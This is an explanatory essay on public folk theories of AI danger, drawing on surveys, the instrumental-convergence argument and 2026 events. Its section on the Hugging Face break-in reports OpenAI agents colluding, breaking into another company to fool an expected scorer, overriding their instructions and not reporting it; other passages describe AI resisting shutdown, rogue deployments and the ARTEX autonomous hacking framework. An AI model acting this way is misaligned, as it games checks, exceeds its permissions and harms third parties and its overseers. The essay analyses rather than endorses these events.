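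Cave and colleagues also asked people to describe AI to a friend before showing them any of the stories, so as not to suggest the idea to them. Of the 622 people who answered, 7.7% expressed anxiety, and 36 wrote little more than a word such as "scary" or "creepy". One worried that "we might lose control of our lives if AI takes over". Some people therefore held something like the Frankenstein view unprompted, but far fewer than recognised it when shown it. In an earlier British poll, described in Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016), 36% thought AI threatened humanity's long-term survival. Both polls predate ChatGPT and are now mainly of historical interest.

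Another group of researchers named a questionnaire after the novel. They wanted to test the robotics researcher Frédéric Kaplan's 2004 argument that Western cultures treat making a humanlike being as a transgression in itself, while Japanese culture has no such taboo. They began by asking 335 people in Britain and Japan open questions about how they felt about humanoid robots becoming widespread, and reported the answers in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* (Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues, 2011). About 71% of the Japanese respondents expressed something negative, against just under half of the British, the opposite of what Kaplan's argument would suggest. The British sample may have been unusually friendly to robots, though, because the researchers found it through people who had taken part in robot experiments.

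The team used the answers to write the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, 30 statements that people score from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In *The Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire* (2013), Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn compared responses from 146 people from Western countries and a similar number of Japanese people. One group of statements covered objections of principle, such as that developing humanoid robots is blasphemous, and included a prediction that robots will dominate society. On average, both samples disagreed with these statements, the Westerners (2.55) more strongly than the Japanese (3.06).

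Syrdal and colleagues put more weight on how the answers correlated. Westerners who objected on principle also tended to distrust the people who make robots (a correlation of −0.34), while in Japan the two attitudes were almost unrelated (0.05). They took this as support for Kaplan, since a taboo on creation would affect everything a person thinks about robots. However, a general dislike of new gadgets would have the same effect.

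In early 2014, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn ran a better-controlled survey of 100 people from each country, and this time found the British more negative than the Japanese (*Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*). The countries did not differ on "root anxiety", which combined two statements calling humanoid robots blasphemous with one saying that humans should not study the technology behind them. The average score was 9.9 on a scale from 3 to 21, where 12 is neutral.

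The three surveys do not settle which country is more afraid of robots, but the questionnaire results consistently show that people in both countries, on average, rejected the idea that making a humanlike machine is wrong in itself. Overreach may therefore be the part of the Frankenstein view that has the least public support, even if the novel is best known for it. The questionnaire provides much less evidence about loss of control, which only the statement about robots dominating society addresses directly.

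*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025), a more recent survey, includes a question on the belief that a machine becomes dangerous when it has a mind. The survey was conducted in May 2024 with a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults and with 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It defined subjective experience as having a first-person view of the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with such experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it, and 14% disagreed. Among the researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed.

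The public and the researchers differed more on what a machine can do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought that an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. The survey included no ability that most researchers thought required it. This matters for the Frankenstein view because someone who believes that only a feeling machine could do such work, and that feeling machines are the dangerous kind, may be reassured to hear that today's systems feel nothing. At the time of the survey, the typical member of the public put the chance that any AI system had subjective experience at 5%.

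### Why the view is reasonable

Victor Frankenstein does not know what he has made until it opens its eyes, and AI developers are in a similar position. They train a model instead of writing out its behaviour, so they have to test it to find out what it does, and the tests can miss some of its behaviour.

Failures are tolerable with most inventions because engineers learn from them and fix the next version. This method works only if the makers stay in charge after a failure. A machine that can plan better than its makers might work around the repair or prevent it. In *Frankenstein*, the creature tells Victor, "thou hast made me more powerful than thyself". If a machine can resist repair, people have to be careful before they build it, when they have the least evidence that anything is wrong.

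The Frankenstein view is stronger than the other two folk theories because it recognizes that good intentions do not remove the danger. People who worry only about criminals have no reason to examine a well-meaning laboratory, and people who trust a list of rules assume that the machine will follow it.

This view applies equally well to every powerful invention, so it cannot distinguish a dangerous machine from a harmless one. People have predicted disaster from many technologies that never escaped human control. The view also does not explain why a machine would escape. The creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* wants company and then revenge, as a human being would. A computer has no childhood and does not get lonely, so a sceptic can fairly ask why it would want anything at all.

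### Loss of control without a monster

AI researchers have an answer that does not depend on human feelings. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out much of it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom made it widely known in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In simplified form, the argument goes like this:

1. Developers train a system to score well on something they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want.
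2. A capable system finds ways to raise the score that the developers did not foresee.
3. Some steps help with almost any goal, such as gaining information, money or access to computers. Staying switched on is another. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them.
4. A system that plans better than people do could take such steps before anyone managed to prevent it.

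The system need not hate anyone or feel anything. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without malice whenever the move helps it win.

On this account, the machine's "will of its own" is only the pursuit of a target that its makers set badly. No one needs to have broken a taboo, but people still lose control of the machine, and everyone may be harmed as a result. The two views differ in practice over which warning signs matter. A person who expects a monster will watch for hostility, and will relax if the machine is polite or if experts agree that it is not conscious. If the researchers are right, neither fact is reassuring, because the trouble comes from a system pursuing its task as effectively as it can.

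The researchers' argument also has weak points. Step 3 assumes that a trained system pursues one goal steadily over time, and a language model may not. Step 4 was about the future when Omohundro and Bostrom wrote, and people disagree about how close that future is now. According to an online summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, AI agents inside four leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments". The agents did not have the means to make these deployments robust against a company actively trying to shut them down.

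### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, using one specified weakness to break into a practice target and bring back a piece of secret data as proof. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended.

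OpenAI let three outside researchers study what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning each agent wrote before acting. "Motive" here means the reason that appears in this text.

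The investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to an AI model that was often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

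The agents' main motive was to pass the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret data without doing the task, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer reached in the wrong way. They hoped to find information about this scorer at Hugging Face. An AI model analysed 100 agents who joined at the busiest time and classified 97 as interested in the scorer. This was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, while roughly 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. OpenAI had never set up the transcript check that the agents were trying to defeat.

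The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, and agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task. This counts against the rule-list view, which implies that someone left out a rule. One agent noted the restriction and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More enforcement would not obviously have helped either, because the agents went to Hugging Face largely to fool a scorer that they expected to enforce the rule. A defender of the rule-list view can still reply that OpenAI relied on the wrong kind of rule. A working technical barrier between the agents would probably have prevented the cooperation, whatever they had understood about their instructions.

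The Frankenstein view fits the events better than the motive. For days, agents did things their maker had not intended, and did them on another company's computers. Someone who expects a rebellion would also expect hostility to humans, a wish for freedom and efforts to hide from the makers. The investigators report no such hostility. Agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but rarely, and only weakly, about hiding from people. The investigators also found only three to six agents that considered reporting what was going on, and none that reported it.

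Some passages do sound like Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. One agent responded to the message board with "We've found other agents!", and many wrote about helping their "peers" or "the collective". But models learn to write from human text, so excited wording is poor evidence that a model is excited. OpenAI had also trained the agents to cooperate with one another in certain cases. The investigators mention this as a possible, more mundane explanation, but they had no mandate to pursue it.

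The researchers' argument fits the motive much better. The agents were trying to score well, and 66 of the 100 showed an interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure, which are useful for almost any goal. The record is less clear on whether they tried to stay switched on. Many agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own run, so that others might learn something. This is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive, and it suggests that Russell's coffee robot is a poor model of an agent that works as part of a large group.

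Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It did not readily stop the agents, but most of those carrying out the attack stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The attack therefore falls well short of the experts' definition, under which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Agents kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but that activity was outside the investigation's scope.

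The investigators describe nobody with ill intent behind the attack, though people who hold the bad-actors view would expect such a person. The agents began with ordinary test tasks, and any further assignments came from other agents. OpenAI made the attack possible by choosing to test hacking skills and running tens of thousands of agents at once. Those choices are a reason to hold the company responsible, but they aren't the deliberate harm that the bad-actors view is about.

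Latour argues that the maker's fault in the novel is neglect, and this reading fits the incident surprisingly well. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, though Wijk and colleagues do not say when the company noticed. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation. It paused some tests, replaced the system the agents had used to communicate, and approved a restart on 7 July. By 8 July agents were exchanging messages again.

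It is less clear whether OpenAI also neglected something in training, as Victor neglected his creature by running away the night he brought it to life. The investigators had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose or whether the company's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to examine both, including whether particular training runs rewarded the misconduct.

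### Whether the story misleads people

Critics of the Frankenstein view object that it makes people think of software as a person and distracts them from harm that AI is already doing. Cave and colleagues found that a quarter of the people who described AI in their survey mentioned robots, and they worry that this picture draws attention to armed killer robots and away from biased algorithms. When a Google engineer claimed in 2022 that a language model had subjective experience, some critics called the claim a distraction from more pressing risks.

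The claim that fear of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms can be tested. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi did so in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). People who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The result may not apply to novels and films, which are stronger than headlines, or to legislatures, which have limited time. A parliament that spends its session on runaway machines may still not get to biased hiring software. But the evidence does not support the simple version of the objection, in which one fear pushes out the other. Since July 2026 it has also been harder to treat agents that act against their instructions as a purely future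 problem.

The charge that the story humanises software is stronger. A partial defence is that people can often predict what a system will do by describing it in terms of goals. Wijk and colleagues write of agents that "believed" and "wanted" things because there is hardly a shorter way to explain 70,000 messages and files. The language does harm when people use it for more than prediction. They may look for hatred and overlook a badly designed test, or conclude that a machine without feelings is safe.

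People who hold this view may also blame the machine instead of the company that made it. Victor Frankenstein blames his creature for most of Mary Shelley's novel. The essay in The New Atlantis argues that he mistakes disgust at what he has done for disgust at the creature. A newspaper reader who learns that OpenAI's agents "went rogue" could make the same mistake and never ask who approved the restart on 7 July.

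## The view that only bad actors make AI dangerous

When AI does harm, people who hold the bad-actors view look for a person who intended it. They do not fear the machine itself. The most direct evidence of this reasoning comes from interviews that FrameWorks Institute researchers held with 25 Americans in October 2020, described in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte et al., 2021).

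Each interview lasted about two hours. The interviewers asked open questions about technology and AI in general, then turned to the use of AI in policing, child welfare or health care. They were most interested in predictive algorithms, programs that use past data to estimate what will happen. A police force might use one to decide where to patrol, and a child welfare agency might use one to judge which children are at risk of abuse.

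### Spoons, hammers and glitches

The reasoning starts from the belief that technology is objective. Participants thought of it as a product of science and numbers, free of the emotions that cloud human judgement. They spoke of data being "fed" into AI, which then "spits out" an answer. They cared a great deal about whether the data was accurate but gave little thought to how the AI processed it. They assumed that accurate data would lead to a correct answer.

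They also believed that the people who make technology mean well. They thought tools exist to make life easier, and they compared computers and phones to spoons and hammers.

Participants saw AI as an objective tool made by well-meaning people, so they treated any harm it caused as an exception. Sometimes they blamed a malfunction. They knew that AI could make mistakes, even fatal ones in medical diagnosis, but they attributed these to "glitches and inaccuracies" in a technology they still considered more accurate and less biased than people. Otherwise, they blamed whoever was using the AI.

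Participants' proposed remedies followed from this view. They wanted experts to train users, and they expected big technology companies to police their own products. They also thought that government should monitor AI companies for unethical behaviour, especially once they had recognised that AI could hurt people. Someone who thinks that most of the industry is honest and a few members are not could reasonably want both self-policing and government monitoring.

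The same belief made participants relaxed about surveillance, since people who expect AI to harm only the guilty have little reason to ask how often it will wrongly flag innocent people. Conklin and colleagues expected to hear worries about "Big Brother" and heard almost none. Participants mostly saw AI-powered cameras as a good way to catch criminals and child abusers. One suggested implanting chips in at-risk children so that social workers could watch over them around the clock.

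Some participants also talked about robots taking over the world, because they assumed that AI would keep improving until it surpassed people. They could therefore apply the bad-actors view to a police computer and something like the Frankenstein view to the distant future.

### What 25 interviews can show

The researchers were looking for ways of thinking that Americans share, and a small sample can reveal those if the participants are varied enough. According to the methods supplement, FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI*, the patterns the team reports typically appeared in the large majority of interviews. Twelve participants called themselves Democrats, seven Republicans, and six independents or something else. Only one had no education beyond high school, and only four were 60 or older. The team judged the sample large enough because further interviews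 had stopped revealing new patterns, a point researchers call "saturation".

We can infer very little about percentages from a sample of 25 people. If FrameWorks Institute had picked the participants at random from the whole population, and 20 of them had reasoned in this way, the true share of Americans who do so could still plausibly have been anywhere from 59% to 93%. In fact, a marketing firm recruited the participants, and the researchers didn't publish a count of how many reasoned this way. Researchers can also reach saturation and still miss a minority view. If one American in 20 holds some belief, there is a 28% chance that none of 25 randomly chosen people will hold it.

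Conklin and colleagues wrote for campaigners who want stronger rules on AI, and they present the public's beliefs as "obstacles" to that. Another team might have heard the same interviews and described a reasonable trust in technology. The interviews also took place in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, when the examples of AI that participants thought of most readily included Alexa and Fitbit watches. They are good evidence that Americans could draw on this chain of reasoning then, but not that they still reason this way.

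### Later surveys of the public and of experts

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey that asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why, and classifies the explanations of the 342 who disagreed. The most common objection, raised by 36% of them, was that other problems mattered more.

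Only 8.8%, or about 30 people, wrote that AI would be under human control. "It will only do as programed," one explained. Another 5% thought AI could not cause harm, typically because it was not sentient or intelligent enough. One of them came very close to the bad-actors view and wanted no safeguard except "tags for humans using it fraudulently". A respondent who thought the extinction risk was overblown saw more danger in "governments around the world using the tech on their own people".

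The 8.8% does not estimate how many Americans hold the bad-actors view, because respondents wrote short answers and may have left out beliefs they took for granted, and the researchers did not analyse answers from people who agreed with the statement. The category is also mixed. One person in it wrote that AI "should be easy to program to act in responsible ways", which is closer to the rule-list view. Rethink Priorities adds that people may not know their real reasons and may invent some afterwards.

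Some experts also think of AI as a tool. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who research or build AI systems and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People in one cluster tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, that claims of catastrophic risk were overstated, and that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI. People in the other cluster expected advanced AIs to act as agents and develop a drive to preserve themselves. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

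| Statement | Share of all experts who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

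The three groups gave similar answers about self-preservation but differed far more about the off switch. Many academics and engineers therefore seem to expect that a machine would prefer to stay on, but that they could still turn it off.

Field reports that 15% of the experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about ways to supervise it, so the worry may have come first. Participants in the same survey also read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed.

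The sample was also small. About 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and only about 25 of those knew scalable oversight well, so 15% means roughly four people. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through a single fellowship programme. Field also did not ask whether harm comes only from ill-intentioned people, which is half of the bad-actors view. One expert volunteered that the pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", but a single comment can't show how common that opinion is.

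The newest of these studies, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), points partly the other way. It surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 about Waso, a fictional chatbot. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios, such as asking Waso for a recipe or for help with a parking ticket. About half read only the intended use and described what might go wrong. Nearly 28% of their answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% mentioned made-up information, but very few mentioned malicious use.

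If these participants had believed that AI does harm only when bad people use it, they should have mentioned bad people more often. However, most of the scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, and few people imagine themselves as malicious. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The other participants also read about something going wrong, and they generally rated failures caused by how people used Waso as the most likely. Everyone who read about students breaking the rules by using it to write essays thought this very likely. But these failures included careless uses, such as a lawyer filing Waso's text in court without checking it, as well as malicious ones.

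Li and colleagues also asked who should deal with the potential harms of such systems. Participants answered in their own words and could name several groups. Almost half (48.9%) named government or regulators and 46.7% named AI companies, while 11.6% named users and 7.1% the general public. About 30% wanted several groups to share the work. By contrast, participants in the 2020 interviews put most of the responsibility on individual users and technology companies. The two studies' methods differ too much to show whether opinion has shifted. Who should fix a problem is also a separate question from who caused it. One participant, for example, wanted strong regulation precisely because people could use AI "to steal, scam, cheat".

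Some of the reasoning that Conklin and colleagues described was still present almost five years later, when one of Li and colleagues' participants wrote, "I feel like AI is non biased and fact based." But 93% of that sample already used generative AI, so the results may not hold for Americans who avoid it. Together, these studies provide more evidence that people see AI as an objective or controllable tool than that they think only bad people make it harmful.

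### The hacking campaigns of autumn 2026

The best recent example supporting the bad-actors view is ARTEX, a program released in July 2026. Network owners hire testers to attack their systems and find weak points before criminals do, and ARTEX uses AI agents to automate this work. Once the operator sets a goal, the program splits it into steps, runs hacking tools and uses the results to select the next step. It can work on many targets at once. Anyone could download it, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

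By late autumn, several governments were warning about such programs:

- Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, relates. Attackers also reportedly used ARTEX to break into the European Commission's systems.
- The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, according to CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026).
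- Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports.
- On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October.

Microsoft attributed one campaign to a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group's agents tried to sign in to the cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations, and in several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The security company CrowdStrike linked another China-based group to attacks on more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and found that it planted malicious software at nine of them.

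In the campaigns that investigators have documented, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks. A hired tester and a spy can run identical copies of ARTEX, but they differ in permission and purpose. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly says that AI will probably not change what hostile groups want but will make them faster and more efficient. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes hackers with a new tool. Its title suggests a machine with plans of its own, but the bureau uses "Super Intelligence" because a presidential order requires that term for AI.

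The history of ARTEX also supports the view that controlling the tool is pointless. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse. By 24 November a search had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which had first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but the program was still spreading.

Punishing the attackers has not worked well so far either. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI announced no arrests or charges and named no culprits when it issued its warning. A group working for a foreign state has little to fear from an American court. The NCSC puts more weight on the victims' defences. It found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything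 it had seen. Someone who thinks only about bad actors may overlook the organisation that left its network open to them.

The campaigns show that ill-intentioned people can do a great deal of harm with AI, but they cannot show that AI is harmless when other people use it.

### Regulating use instead of development

Much of the law already depends on intent. A person who kills deliberately commits a more serious crime than one who kills by accident. The main American hacking statute, passed in 1986, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission, whether they use an AI agent or type the commands themselves.

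Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm also known as a16z, has based a policy argument on this view. The firm had opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an essay published the following January, Perault (2025) argues that governments should regulate how people use AI, not how companies build it. If someone attacks another person with a hammer, he writes, the law punishes the attacker, and lawmakers do not write special rules for making hammers.

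Perault thinks existing law already covers most of the harm, because "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". Fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, is still fraud. On this view, prosecutors may need money and technical training to bring such cases, but they rarely need new statutes.

Perault also argues from the history of the internet. American lawmakers put no special duties on the developers of the protocols that carry web pages and email. Other developers built on those protocols freely, and the law dealt with people who used the internet to commit crimes.

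Rules about how to build a model are also costly to follow. A large company can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to the task, but a start-up cannot, so such rules could leave consumers with a few big suppliers. In Marketplace's radio interview *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Perault called rules on development "a tax on math".

Finally, Perault's colleagues doubt that rules on development would reach the right people. In a16z's *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, they compare such rules to a bank shot in billiards, in which the player bounces the ball off the side of the table. To stop fraud, they argue, prosecuting fraudsters makes more sense than requiring everyone who builds a useful tool to assess whether a fraudster might want it. In the a16z podcast episode *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, they add that rules on development are hard to define,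 easy to evade and soon out of date.

The firm invests in AI companies and would gain from lighter rules on developers, but that does not make its argument wrong. The argument's weakness is its comparison of AI with a hammer. Legislators rarely regulate how hammers are designed, but they do regulate cars, medicines and aircraft, because a badly designed one can kill people whatever its user intends. Conklin and colleagues suggest that campaigners compare AI with cars and seat belts for this reason. The argument therefore depends on whether AI is more like a hammer or a car. The comparison with internet protocols has a similar problem, since an AI agent decides what to do next and an email protocol only delivers messages.

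Punishment also comes after the harm. That may be acceptable for fraud, since a court can order the fraudster to repay the money, but it is much less acceptable for an attack with a biological weapon.

*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which a16z published later, partly meets this objection. It begins with "Punish harmful uses of AI", but it also suggests that a government office test models for abilities such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. Testing for the second ability would make little sense if AI were only a tool. The roadmap would also require developers of the most powerful models to publish basic facts about them, and it accepts that Congress should take the lead on regulating development.

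A legislator can favor regulating how AI is used without believing that only bad actors make it dangerous. They might want to protect small companies, or doubt that anyone can yet write good rules for developers. So a vote for such a law is weak evidence of what they think makes AI dangerous.

### Harm without a villain

The bad-actors view does not account for AI harm that nobody intended. Conklin and colleagues give the example of police software trained on arrest records. Suppose the residents of two districts each commit 100 offences a year. The police spend twice as many hours in the first district, so they make 40 arrests there and 20 in the second. A program trained on these records estimates that the first district has twice as much crime and recommends twice as many patrols there. The police follow the recommendation, make 40 and 20 arrests again, and take this as proof that the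 program was right.

Every arrest record in this example is accurate, so the check that the FrameWorks Institute participants relied on would find nothing wrong. The program has no glitch, and nobody used it with bad intent. Yet people in the first district are twice as likely to be arrested for the same behaviour, and the program helps maintain that disparity. Conklin and colleagues argue that racism has shaped where police make arrests in the United States, and that the burden therefore falls mainly on Black people and other minorities.

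People who hold the bad-actors view can reply that the bias came from the police and the program only copied it. This is largely true, and better policing would improve the data. But it doesn't show that anyone is misusing the program now. A police chief who also believes that computers are objective is less likely to question the patrol plan than if a sergeant had proposed it.

A more practical reply, in a16z's roadmap, is that civil rights law should apply to a company whose AI tool discriminates in hiring or housing. That could work, because American employment law does not always require bad intent. Since a 1971 Supreme Court decision, an employer can break the law by using a test that disproportionately shuts out one racial group and has no good business reason, even if the employer meant no harm. In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, although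 people can still bring their own lawsuits. So a law on how AI is used can deal with unintended harm, but only where it does not depend on finding a bad actor.

Ordinary errors are another difficulty for this view. In one of Li and colleagues' scenarios, based on a reported incident, a chatbot tells the owner of a dog with diarrhoea that the dog is dying, recommends putting it down and lists nearby clinics. The people FrameWorks Institute interviewed would probably have called this a glitch. But a chatbot may give similar advice to thousands of owners, and then the fault lies in how the company built or tested it. If people can attribute any harm to either a glitch or a bad actor, no incident will lead them to examine the system's design.

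AI agents also challenge this view because they can take harmful steps that no user asked for, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the government's standards institute listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting and responding to incidents with "rogue AI agents". About six weeks later, CISA also issued its alert about hackers who deliberately use agents in attacks.

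The natural reply is that some person always chose to start the agent and give it internet access. A court can hold that person or company responsible for carelessness, as it can with the owner of a badly maintained lorry. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody will have to pay for the damage, but it changes the theory, because a company can be careless without meaning harm. Even if everyone involved meant well, investigators would have to examine how the company tested and supervised its agents to prevent the next incident.

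## How common each view is in different countries

Pollsters have asked people in dozens of countries how they feel about AI, but they seldom ask what people think makes it dangerous. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) reviewed this research in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, using a database of about 1,800 survey questions. They warn that results depend heavily on how researchers word a question, whom they ask and when. Most of the surveys they cover come from North America and Europe.

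Such surveys show in which countries people worry about AI and whom they trust to deal with it, and a few questions come fairly close to measuring support for one of the three views. But they cannot give the percentage of Brazilians or South Koreans who hold, say, the Frankenstein view.

### Worry and trust in the largest surveys

The polling company Ipsos runs a yearly survey called the AI Monitor. The 2025 round covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). On average, 52% said that products using AI made them nervous, and 59% said that such products had more benefits than drawbacks. In the 2026 round, which covered 32 countries, an average of 50% said they were nervous.

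In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG published a larger survey, mostly about work, of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Among employees, 53% trusted AI at work, meaning that they would rely on its output and give it the information it needs. Trust was highest in emerging economies such as India, China and Nigeria. But the survey was conducted online, and the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and well educated, so their answers are weak evidence about Nigeria as a whole.

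Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveys people by telephone or in person in most countries, so its samples are better for comparing whole populations. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports its 2025 survey of 28,333 adults in 24 countries, plus separate samples in the United States. The table shows how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, and how many trusted their own country to regulate it effectively.

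| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Trust own country to regulate AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 36% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 57% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 54% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% |

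Fewer than half of Kenyans had heard even a little about AI, yet about nine in ten told the interviewer how its growing use made them feel. Many of them must have formed a view on the spot, so it would be a mistake to treat their answers as evidence of a theory of machine behaviour.

Pew did not survey China in 2025. In the Ipsos data, respondents in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI products, and fewer than half in either country were nervous. Ipsos's Chinese samples tend to be more urban and better educated than the population, so the Chinese public as a whole may be less enthusiastic.

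In its newest round, Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries from February to June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries, according to Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026). It is still rising among young Americans, and by June 2026, 55% of those under 30 were more concerned than excited, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

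Five days after Pew published its global results, Gallup published a survey that also covered 37 countries, and its results looked much more positive. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more people had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of them. In Pew's 2025 survey, people who were mainly excited outnumbered those who were mainly concerned in only two of 25 countries, Israel and South Korea. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) notes that Gallup's respondents in the West were also unusually worried, so the two organisations found a similar pattern across countries. The ranking of countries is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

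Surveys in Britain show how much the wording matters. Pew found 39% of Britons mainly concerned. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% were nervous and 29% excited in the 2026 round of its survey. A third survey, from December 2025, found 69% concerned and 19% excited. Opinion may have shifted a little between these surveys, but they also offered different answers. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 46% of Britons did. Ipsos asked about nervousness and excitement separately, so the same person could report both.

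### Trust in regulators and the rule-list view

None of these surveys included a question about whether a machine would be safe if its makers gave it the right rules. The closest question, about trust in regulators (last column of the table), is only loosely related. A German who trusts the government to regulate AI may expect it to punish fraudsters, inspect companies or ban some products, without believing that machines follow a list of rules.

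Answers to the trust question also depend a lot on politics. In most of the countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely to trust their country to regulate AI. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners did, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. People with a favorable opinion of China, the EU or the United States were also more likely to trust it to regulate AI, so the 61% of Kenyans who trust China to do so are probably expressing a view of China.

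Question wording also affects how much trust Britons express. Pew found that 57% trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, but in the December 2025 survey only 18% expressed any trust in the government's ability to control it. "Your country" includes courts, regulators and Parliament, while many people take "the government" to mean current politicians, whom they are angry with. "Control" also implies more power over AI than "regulate" does.

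### The claim that East Asians lack the Frankenstein view

Writers on robots often claim that the fear of a created mind is Western, and that people in Japan, South Korea and China do not share it. Kaplan made a version of this argument about Japan. The Frankenstein questionnaires were meant to test his argument, but they used small samples and did not settle the matter. The large surveys can better test at least whether East Asians are calmer about AI.

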